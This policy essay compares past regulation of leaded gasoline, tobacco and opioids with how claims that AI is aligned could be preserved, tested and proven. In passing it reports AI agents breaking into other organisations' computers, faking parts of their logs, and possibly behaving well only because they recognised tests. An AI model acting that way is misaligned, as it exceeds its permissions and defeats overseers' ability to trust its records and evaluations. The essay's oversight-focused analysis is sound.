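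A company decides what it publishes and what it lets others examine. For the Hugging Face investigation, OpenAI let METR and Redwood examine only activity from June 26 to July 13, although it had noticed irregularities in May. The investigators also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how the company had responded, two subjects that a court or an attorney general could ask about.

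Arnold and Llerena note that companies that volunteer information attract more scrutiny than those that stay silent. Once a company has claimed to have solved alignment, publishing a contrary result would also mean admitting it was wrong. Anthropic's redactions from METR's November review show that even a cooperative developer will hold back informative evidence.

### Writing less down, and legitimate secrets

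Employees may stop putting their concerns in writing if any memo could end up in court. Cigarette makers advised their staff not to write such memos, and at least one AI developer has lost records in a similar way. In 2023 a federal judge in an antitrust case found that Google had failed to preserve employees' chats, which its system deleted after 24 hours unless employees changed the setting. Some employees had deliberately used those chats to discuss sensitive subjects.

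AI developers have to keep some records, because engineers need logs to train a model and repair its faults. If a rule requires certain tests, a missing record is itself suspicious. Arnold and Llerena suggest letting companies combine and anonymize reports, so that they are not punished immediately for finding a problem. None of this would preserve doubts that people only voice aloud. Reporting duties may therefore produce more data about models while making people less frank in writing about what the data mean.

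Some secrecy is justified. A detailed account of how an agent broke out of a test could help criminals, and training methods are worth a great deal to competitors. But neither concern justifies letting only the company see the evidence, since a regulator or auditor could read the full version while the public gets a summary.

Companies can abuse secrecy, as R.J. Reynolds did when it claimed legal privilege over thousands of scientific documents. SB 53 requires developers to describe and justify redactions in the documents they publish, as far as the reasons for secrecy allow. Someone outside the company could also check a random sample of the redacted passages, as the special master did in Minnesota.

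### What to keep now

A company normally has to preserve evidence only once it expects a lawsuit. Before then, it may delete most records on its usual schedule. SB 53 requires developers to keep the unredacted versions of published documents for five years, and the EU's code requires those who sign it to keep model documentation for ten years. Neither rule clearly covers all the raw material that an examiner would need to test an old alignment claim.

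| Record | What a later examiner could learn |
|---|---|
| Training logs, including what the graders could see | Whether training taught the model to hide misbehaviour, as in Google's accident with Gemini |
| All evaluations, including failed and abandoned ones | Whether the company published only its best results |
| Objections from staff and the replies | Whether decision-makers knew of doubts |
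| Models' full reasoning and actions | What the models did, including things that nobody noticed at the time |

The count of evaluations needs to include every run, published or not. If a company ran a test forty times with small changes and published only the one version its model passed, the published result could be accurate and still mislead readers.

Storing everything would be expensive and would threaten users' privacy, since transcripts contain medical and financial secrets. A copyright case against OpenAI shows a possible compromise. In May 2025 a judge ordered the company to preserve ChatGPT conversations it would otherwise have deleted, and users objected. The order ended within months, and the court later required OpenAI to give the plaintiffs, including *The New York Times*, a sample of 20 million conversations with users' identities removed. To preserve evidence about alignment,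 a company could keep a random sample of ordinary use and everything from training, testing and its internal agents.

Unlike tobacco companies, AI companies also need to protect their records from their own products. The agents in the Hugging Face break-in faked parts of their logs, so companies need to store records where the models cannot change them.

### When the files contain no contradiction

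If a developer's leaders are sincerely mistaken about alignment, as Robert Kehoe seems to have been about lead, their files will contain no admissions and their employees will have no secret to reveal. The company will probably have a good defence under SB 53 if the belief was reasonable, and securities fraud generally requires more than an honest mistake.

A model could also mislead its developer. *Florida Attorney General seeks emergency order to restrict ChatGPT* (Sutton, 2026) reports that Florida's motion describes incidents in which OpenAI's systems broke into other organisations' computers, sometimes without the company knowing. A company's internal records cannot document incidents it has not noticed. If a model behaved well because it recognised its tests, those records would be full of good results, and a court order to release them would make the false safety claim look stronger.

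Raw records could still help where memos could not. Greenland's snow had preserved decades of industrial lead before anyone measured it there. Stored transcripts could similarly contain signs of misbehaviour that the developer's tools missed. Anthropic's first search, for example, missed one of the four break-ins by its models. But somebody outside the company would need a reason to look again, access to the records and a better method than the developer used.

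## What made governments act, and who must prove safety

The United States began removing lead from gasoline because it damaged catalytic converters. The evidence about health was still incomplete when the first federal rules appeared in 1973, and much of the evidence that now seems decisive came later. Herbert Needleman published his study of children's teeth in 1979, and the expert panel that accepted Clair Patterson's estimate of the natural level of lead reported in 1980.

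### The catalytic converter

The Clean Air Act of 1970 required carmakers to cut the carbon monoxide and unburned fuel in new cars' exhaust by about 90% within five years. Their most practical way to comply was the catalytic converter, which passes exhaust over a thin coating of platinum and palladium. These metals help the gases burn to carbon dioxide and water. Lead in the exhaust coats the metals and keeps the gases from reaching them, so several tankfuls of leaded gasoline can ruin a converter.

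General Motors had introduced leaded gasoline and owned half of the Ethyl Corporation until 1962. But in January 1970, GM's president, Edward Cole, called for removing lead from gasoline so that catalytic converters would work. Carmakers now needed unleaded fuel to obey the law, so the additive makers faced opposition from a powerful industry. On January 10, 1973, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) ordered larger filling stations to sell at least one unleaded grade by mid-1974.

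The burden of proof stayed on the people who wanted lead removed from fuel, where Robert Kehoe had put it in 1925. But harm to a catalytic converter was much easier to prove than harm to a child. Engineers could run leaded fuel through a converter and measure the result in weeks, without having to agree on what measurements of blood, bones or IQ showed.

The converter rule protected new cars but did not ban leaded fuel. Stations kept selling it for older cars, and some owners of new cars bought it because it was cheaper. EPA surveys in the early 1980s found that more than one in ten cars designed for unleaded fuel were running on leaded.

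### The separate health rule

The EPA had also been considering health-based limits on lead since January 1971. Critics attacked its first review of the evidence so heavily that it stopped trying to say how much lead in the air was dangerous. Instead, it asked how much lead people were getting from gasoline, on top of what they already got from food and paint. An environmental group sued over the delay, and in October 1973 a court gave the agency 30 days to decide.

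On November 28, 1973, the EPA ordered refiners to reduce lead over five years to an average of 0.5 grams per gallon across all the gasoline they made. Ethyl, DuPont and others challenged the order in court. The case ended in 1976, when the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled in *Ethyl Corporation v. Environmental Protection Agency* on how much proof the agency needed. About 90% of American gasoline still contained lead then, three years after the converter rule.

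The companies disputed how much car exhaust added to the lead in people's bodies. They barely disputed that lead is poisonous in large amounts, that people absorb it from the air, or that cars produced about 90% of the lead in the air. But the EPA estimated that an average adult absorbed 20 to 30 micrograms of lead a day from food alone, and some children also ate old paint. Because people were exposed to several sources at once, studies could not easily isolate the effect of any one source.

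### What "will endanger" meant

The Clean Air Act let the EPA control an additive if its emissions "will endanger the public health or welfare". Ethyl argued that the agency had to prove actual harm from lead in gasoline alone. The EPA took the phrase to mean a significant risk of harm, and it counted lead from gasoline together with lead from all other sources.

A three-judge panel first sided with Ethyl, setting the rule aside by two votes to one in December 1974 and publishing its reasons the following January. All nine of the court's judges then reheard the case and upheld the rule by five votes to four on March 19, 1976. In June, the Supreme Court declined to hear an appeal.

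Judge J. Skelly Wright wrote for the majority that a hurricane can endanger a town without harming it, so a law about danger must allow action before any injury. He also compared the provision's wording with that of another section of the act, which covers pollutants that have an "adverse effect" on health. He reasoned that Congress had asked for proof of actual harm there and had chosen different words for fuel additives.

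Ethyl's fallback argument was that harm must at least be probable. Wright answered that danger depends on both the chance of harm and its severity, so the EPA could act on "a lesser risk of a greater harm". He added that the agency had ordered a gradual reduction in lead rather than an immediate ban.

Judge Malcolm Wilkey, dissenting, thought past harm was the only convincing proof of future harm. He also objected that the EPA used studies of traffic police, tunnel staff and garage mechanics, who breathed far more exhaust than most people. According to the Environmental Law Reporter's *Precautionary Controls* (1976), he pointed out that the agency had rejected some studies for failing to account for other sources of lead but relied on others with the same flaw.

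The majority answered that studies finding an association deserve more weight than studies finding none, because the many other influences on people's health tend to hide real effects. This is only partly convincing, since hidden differences between people can also create a false association, as Ronald Fisher had argued about smoking. Wilkey's complaint about the agency's choice of studies therefore had some merit.

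Both opinions, however, accepted that the studies were inconclusive. The judges disagreed about what should happen in that situation, and one vote decided the case. If the law's wording had been "has harmed" instead of "will endanger", the additive makers could probably have carried on despite the same studies.

### The rollback that produced tighter limits

The health rule limited the average lead content across all of a refiner's gasoline, including the unleaded, so it allowed more lead in each leaded gallon as catalytic converters spread and the unleaded share grew. If half of the gasoline was unleaded, each leaded gallon could contain 1 gram of lead and the average would still be 0.5 grams. At 60% unleaded, each leaded gallon could contain 1.25 grams.

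In August 1981 a task force on regulation under Vice President George Bush told the EPA to reconsider its limits on lead in gasoline, which small refiners especially disliked. In February 1982 the agency proposed to relax the limits and asked whether it should abandon them. Pediatricians and other health researchers objected, and by then they could cite a federal survey in which Americans' blood lead had fallen along with the lead in gasoline. In October 1982 the EPA tightened the rule instead. It set a limit of 1.1 grams of lead per gallon of leaded gasoline, so refiners could no longer meet the limit by averaging in unleaded gasoline, and it soon ended the special treatment of small refiners.

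EPA economists then studied the cost of a much lower limit. Their February 1985 report estimated the effects in 1986 of cutting the limit from 1.1 grams of lead per gallon of leaded gasoline to 0.1.

| Effect in 1986 | Estimate, in millions of 1983 dollars |
|---|---|
| Less high blood pressure and heart disease in adults | 5,897 |
| Less vehicle maintenance | 914 |
| Less medical care and special teaching for children | 600 |
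| Less of other pollutants, as fewer drivers ruined their converters | 222 |
| Better fuel economy | 187 |
| Total benefits | about 7,800 |
| Extra cost of refining | 608 |

Benefits were nearly 13 times costs. The blood pressure research was new, and the EPA did not rely on it, but the remaining benefits of about $1.9 billion were still three times the costs. In March 1985 the agency ordered refiners to reach 0.5 grams by July and 0.1 by January 1986.

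Leaded gasoline had almost disappeared after that, so histories often give 1986 as the end, but small amounts stayed on sale for another decade. In 1990 Congress voted to ban leaded fuel for road vehicles from the start of 1996. By 1995 it made up less than 1% of gasoline sales.

### Whether a cost-benefit test would have kept lead

The 1985 study is a famous success for cost-benefit analysis, but Frank Ackerman, Lisa Heinzerling and Rachel Massey argued in 2004 that the same method would probably have rejected the phase-down in the early 1970s. Analysts could not then have quantified most of the benefits. The estimated benefit to children depended on the link between gasoline and blood lead, which researchers measured while the phase-down was already reducing both. Analysts also could not have counted the catalytic converters that leaded fuel would ruin, because cars did not yet have them.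 Refining costs would probably have looked higher too, because refiners had not yet bought the equipment for making unleaded fuel.

The table gives some reason to doubt this. Maintenance savings alone exceed the cost of refining, and mechanics knew before 1970 that lead deposits fouled spark plugs and corroded exhaust systems. An analyst in 1973 might have found a modest net benefit without mentioning health. A careful analyst could also have included a rough value for the chance that lead harmed children, instead of counting it as zero because nobody had measured it.

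But a government that acts only on benefits it can already measure will tend to leave unstudied products alone, and will never see what happens when exposure to them falls. Ackerman and his co-authors have a strong argument on this point, regardless of what the maintenance bills of 1973 would have shown.

### Taxes, smoking bans and prescribing rules

Informing people about the dangers of cigarettes had only a limited effect on smoking. By 1999 nearly all Americans accepted that smoking caused lung cancer, but nearly a quarter of adults still smoked. Taxes reduce smoking whether or not smokers accept the evidence. The federal tax on a pack rose from 39 cents to $1.01 in April 2009, and many states also raised theirs.

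Indoor smoking bans shifted the argument from smokers' own risk to the risk they imposed on others. California banned smoking in most indoor workplaces in 1995 and in bars in 1998, which weakened the industry's claim that smoking was a free choice. In 2002 Caroline Fichtenberg and Stanton Glantz reviewed 26 studies of smoke-free workplaces and found that the share of employees who smoked fell by 3.8 percentage points, and that those who kept smoking had about three fewer cigarettes a day.

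Florida is the clearest case of rules changing how doctors supplied opioids. In 2010, 98 of the 100 American doctors who dispensed the most oxycodone from their offices worked there. The state began closing "pill mills" that year and in 2011 barred most doctors from dispensing such drugs themselves. Deaths involving oxycodone fell by about half from 2010 to 2012. Police raids and a harder-to-crush form of OxyContin came in the same period, so the rules probably caused only part of the decline.

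In March 2016, Massachusetts passed the first law limiting an adult's initial opioid prescription to seven days, and most states followed with limits of their own. These laws may have sped up the decline in prescribing, but they cannot have started it, because national prescribing had been falling since 2012.

The opioid case also shows that putting the burden of proof on the maker is not enough if the proof required is too narrow. Since 1962, American drug companies have had to show that a new drug is safe and effective before they sell it, but Purdue Pharma met that requirement for OxyContin without a long trial in people with chronic pain.

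### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. British regulators made the method well known after an explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 people in 1988. The public inquiry recommended that the operator of each platform set out the hazards, explain how it controlled them, and get the regulator to accept the argument. An operator could no longer defend itself just by showing it had followed a list of rules.

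For an AI system, the main claim might be that a model can work as a programmer inside the company without causing a catastrophe. The developer divides this into smaller claims and supports each with evidence. The developer can argue that the model lacks the ability to do great harm, that monitors and restrictions would stop it, or that it would not try. A developer that claims to have solved alignment relies on the last argument, which has the weakest evidence. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report has much of this structure.

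Writing the argument down helps critics challenge particular steps. In a good safety case, the developer also lists what would prove the argument wrong, such as an incident that its monitors should have caught but missed.

Safety cases can still become a formality. In 2006 a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people aboard died. An official review found that the aircraft's safety case was full of errors and had missed the danger, largely because the people who prepared it assumed that an aircraft with thirty years of service must be safe. An AI developer could likewise assume that a system is safe because it has a long record of ordinary use.

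A safety case shifts the burden of proof to the developer only if rejecting it has consequences. If a developer can release its model even when reviewers reject the safety case, critics still have to prove harm.

### The same evidence under two burdens

Suppose a regulator will tolerate at most one serious failure in a million sessions, and a developer has recorded a million sessions without any. The 3/*n* formula puts the highest failure rate consistent with that record at about 3 in a million, so the true rate could be anywhere from zero to about three times the limit.

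| Who must prove the case | What they must show | Does the record show it? | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critics | The rate is above 1 in a million | No, there were no failures | Release |
| The developer | The rate is below 1 in a million | No, it could be 3 in a million | Do not release |

Both decisions follow from the record, and nobody has lied or made a mistake. The developer could meet its burden of proof with three million clean sessions, provided they were independent and resembled future use.

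A regulator can choose between the burdens by comparing the cost of each mistake. Let *p* be the chance that the developer's claim is false, *L* the loss from releasing the system if it is false, and *B* the benefit lost by holding the system back if it is true. Release is the better choice when (1 − *p*)*B* is greater than *pL*, which means:

*p* < *B* ÷ (*B* + *L*)

If a wrongful release and a wrongful delay would be equally harmful, the regulator should allow the release whenever the safety claim is more likely true than false. If a wrongful release would be 99 times as harmful, the regulator should allow it only when the chance that the claim is false is below 1%. Judge Wright's remark about a lesser risk of a greater harm expresses the same idea. This rule is hard to apply to AI because people disagree enormously about both *p* and *L*.

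### Where the burden lies in December 2026

Most existing law lets a developer release a model without persuading anyone that it is safe. Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law* explains that in California a developer must publish a report before release that includes the results of its catastrophic risk assessments. The state does not have to approve the report. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state bills up to June 2026, found that the strictest bills failed and that those that passed mostly reflected what companies already did.

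Companies that sign the European Union's code of practice promise to go ahead with a model only if they judge its most serious risks acceptable. This puts the burden of proof on developers, but they also write the criteria. Companies' own frameworks have the same limitation. Google DeepMind's framework, revised in September 2025, includes a safety case review before release when a model reaches certain dangerous capabilities. Under OpenAI's framework, from April 2025, the company may relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

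The federal government has recently restricted AI models more in practice than in law. On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed an order stating that it created no licensing requirement for AI models. Ten days later, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which removed them from public access. OpenAI then limited the launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, and Axios reported on July 8 that the administration had approved a full release. In the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Adam Conner argues that these steps amount to licensing without a statute.

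Developers may therefore need permission, but outsiders cannot tell what developers must prove to get it. The administration finalized a testing framework in August but had not published it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The advocacy group ARI says the administration regularly delays releases based on unspecified criteria. A company that passed could advertise the approval without outsiders knowing whether the standard was strict or lax.

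Six companies have also made voluntary promises to the White House. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to hire external auditors by December 31 and to have minimum internal standards by January 31, 2027. The auditors have no deadline for finishing, and none of the commitments she lists makes a release depend on their findings. In a September letter published by ARI (2026), a coalition of advocacy groups had asked the Senate for mandatory audits and standards set by government.

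Congress is considering three main bills, and none has passed. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act leaves most of the burden of proof on the government. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026) describes the original version of July 2026, which would require the largest developers to hire a licensed outside body to assess their risk controls continuously. If that body found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to tell the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend the model. The Secretary would have to justify the order at a hearing, and the order would expire after at most 90 days unless the Secretary made a fresh finding. Trahan has since revised the bill, but it still sets no binding federal safety standards, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

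Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3, according to Targeted News Service. The bill would require developers to get a licence before releasing an advanced model.

The SAFE AI Act is a discussion draft from two Democrats and a Republican. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies used or released them, and models would have to meet federal standards. The Secretary of Commerce could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. The Republican sponsor, Celeste Maloy, said developers should "show they've done their homework" before wide use (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Hashim and colleagues consider it the strongest of the three bills, but most of its measures would not start for 18 months.

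| Rule | Status | If the evidence is inconclusive |
|---|---|---|
| State disclosure laws | Enacted in three states | The developer may release |
| EU code of practice | Voluntary | The developer decides by its own criteria |
| White House testing | In use, framework unpublished in September | Unknown |
| FRONTIER Act | Pending | The developer may release unless the government justifies a suspension |
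| MONITOR Act | Pending | No release without approval |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | The developer must meet federal standards, and the government may block |

The order in which a law's parts take effect also matters. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) warns that a proposed federal framework could displace state AI laws before the federal evaluations it relies on exist. Until they do, developers might have to show less than they do now. Companies also try to shape bills. Hashim's *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (2026) argues that a draft bill Anthropic circulated to lawmakers could make it harder to stop the release of a dangerous model.

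### What could play the converter's part

Carmakers came to oppose leaded gasoline because it damaged catalytic converters, whether or not they cared about children's health. The nearest equivalent for AI would be a large industry that would lose money if a claim about alignment were false and could check the claim at little expense.

In late 2025 several American insurers, including W. R. Berkley and Great American, asked state regulators to let them exclude AI-related claims from business policies. Verisk, which writes standard wording for the industry, issued optional exclusions for generative AI that took effect in January 2026. An executive at the insurance broker Aon told the *Financial Times* that insurers could pay for one very large loss at one company, but not for thousands of losses from a single AI supplier's mistake. Identical copies of a model could cause such losses by making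 the same mistake at many companies.

If insurers refused to cover a system whose developer said it had solved alignment, customers would have a good reason to doubt the developer. But a refusal is weak evidence that the system is dangerous, because insurers also exclude risks they have no data to price. Some specialist firms now sell AI cover to companies that pass an assessment, which could reward better evidence. However, no insurer could pay for a true catastrophe, so premiums would not reflect that risk.

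Governments can also override insurers' caution. In the 1950s, American insurers would cover a nuclear power plant for only $60 million. Congress responded in 1957 by promising $500 million of public money per accident and capping the industry's liability at the combined total.

Large customers have more influence over what developers do day to day. Since 2011, American bank supervisors have told banks to test the models they rely on, including those they buy. A bank or hospital could refuse to give an AI agent broad permissions until the developer provided the agent's test records. However, customers mainly protect themselves, so they have little reason to refuse a system that serves them well but could harm others. Drivers in 1925 likewise had little reason to give up leaded gasoline, which made their engines run more smoothly.

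Rival developers understand the technology best, and one that sold a more limited or better-verified system would gain from a strict standard. But most sell similar models trained in similar ways, so if one developer's model failed a test, the others' would probably fail too. Cigarette makers in that position chose to act together.

None of these groups yet resembles the carmakers of 1970. General Motors profited from leaded gasoline for decades, and turned against it when a smog law made lead a threat to its own business. Liability law might similarly change incentives in AI. The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. Insurers would then have potential losses to price, and investors would have a reason to ask for proof of safety.

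### What people would use instead

The makers of leaded gasoline benefited greatly from the belief that nothing could replace it. In 1970, Congress required the EPA to find, before banning a fuel additive for health reasons, that the likely replacement would not be equally dangerous. This precaution was sensible, because MTBE, one of the chemicals refiners later used in place of lead, contaminated drinking water in many places.

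If a claim to have solved alignment failed, the simplest alternative would be to delay the new model and keep customers on the older one. Developers could also release the new model with fewer permissions, so that a person must approve any payment or change to an important system. For many jobs a narrower system would do, such as one that reads medical scans and cannot browse the internet or write programs. Each option has drawbacks. For example, human approval is slow, and people who approve hundreds of requests a day stop reading them.

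These substitutes work less well inside AI companies, where developers use models to build the next generation. A company that delayed would fall behind its competitors in research as well as sales. The SAFE AI Act addresses this by letting a federal body limit how fast capabilities grow and require human oversight of the work. These rules would apply to every covered developer at once.

Regulators will find it easier to reject a safety claim if someone has already worked out a substitute for the product. Otherwise they will have to choose between accepting the product and giving up its benefits, which is the choice Frank Howard of Standard Oil offered in 1925.

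### The case against a strict burden

Holding back a safe system can also injure people. Waymo itself estimates that its cars had about 840 fewer injury crashes by June 2026 than human drivers would have had over the same distance. A regulator that demanded proof of near-perfect safety before the first ride would have prevented that benefit, and nobody could have identified the people injured as a result. Advanced AI could have much larger benefits in medicine, so delaying it could do more harm.

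A burden of proof that rises with the stakes would let limited uses begin early and reserve the strictest demands for systems that nobody could easily recall. Waymo, for example, earned its permissions in stages, starting with few cars in a few places. This is a better answer to concerns about delay than the usual one, that delay is temporary and a catastrophe may not be. The usual answer is persuasive for the most dangerous systems, but some patients die while waiting for a treatment, so delay can also do permanent harm.

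A strict burden of proof might also help careless rivals. If American developers had to wait while others did not, customers could turn to Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot, whose evidence of safety might be no better. The lead rules avoided this problem because they applied to all gasoline sold in the United States, wherever the oil came from. A law could treat AI products the same way, but it could not stop a foreign developer from using a powerful model in its own country. Only an international agreement would fully solve the problem, and reaching one may take a long time.

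The most serious difficulty is that nobody may be able to meet the standard. The Institute for Security and Technology points out that the methods, metrics and certified assessors needed to test for loss of control do not exist yet, so a law that demanded proof of alignment today would amount to a ban. Supporters of a strict burden of proof answer that developers will invest more in measurement if they cannot sell without it. When Congress set car emission limits in 1970, carmakers said they could not meet them and had no catalytic converter ready for production. But those limits specified a quantity of gas that laboratories could measure, and nobody can yet specify an equivalent number for alignment.

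Conner raises a different objection, about who judges the proof. He accepts that a government may need to stop a dangerous model, but warns that an administration could use that power to favour friends and punish critics. He mentions the Trump administration's long legal fight with Anthropic. Published criteria, written reasons and court review would reduce this risk. The FRONTIER Act includes versions of the last two for emergency orders.

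A milder rule, modeled on American advertising law, would avoid some of these problems. Since the 1970s, the Federal Trade Commission has required advertisers to have a reasonable basis for a factual claim before they publish it. Under a similar rule for AI, a developer could sell a model with honest warnings but could not claim to have solved alignment until it had evidence. This would put the burden of proof on the company making the claim, but it would not keep a dangerous system off the market.
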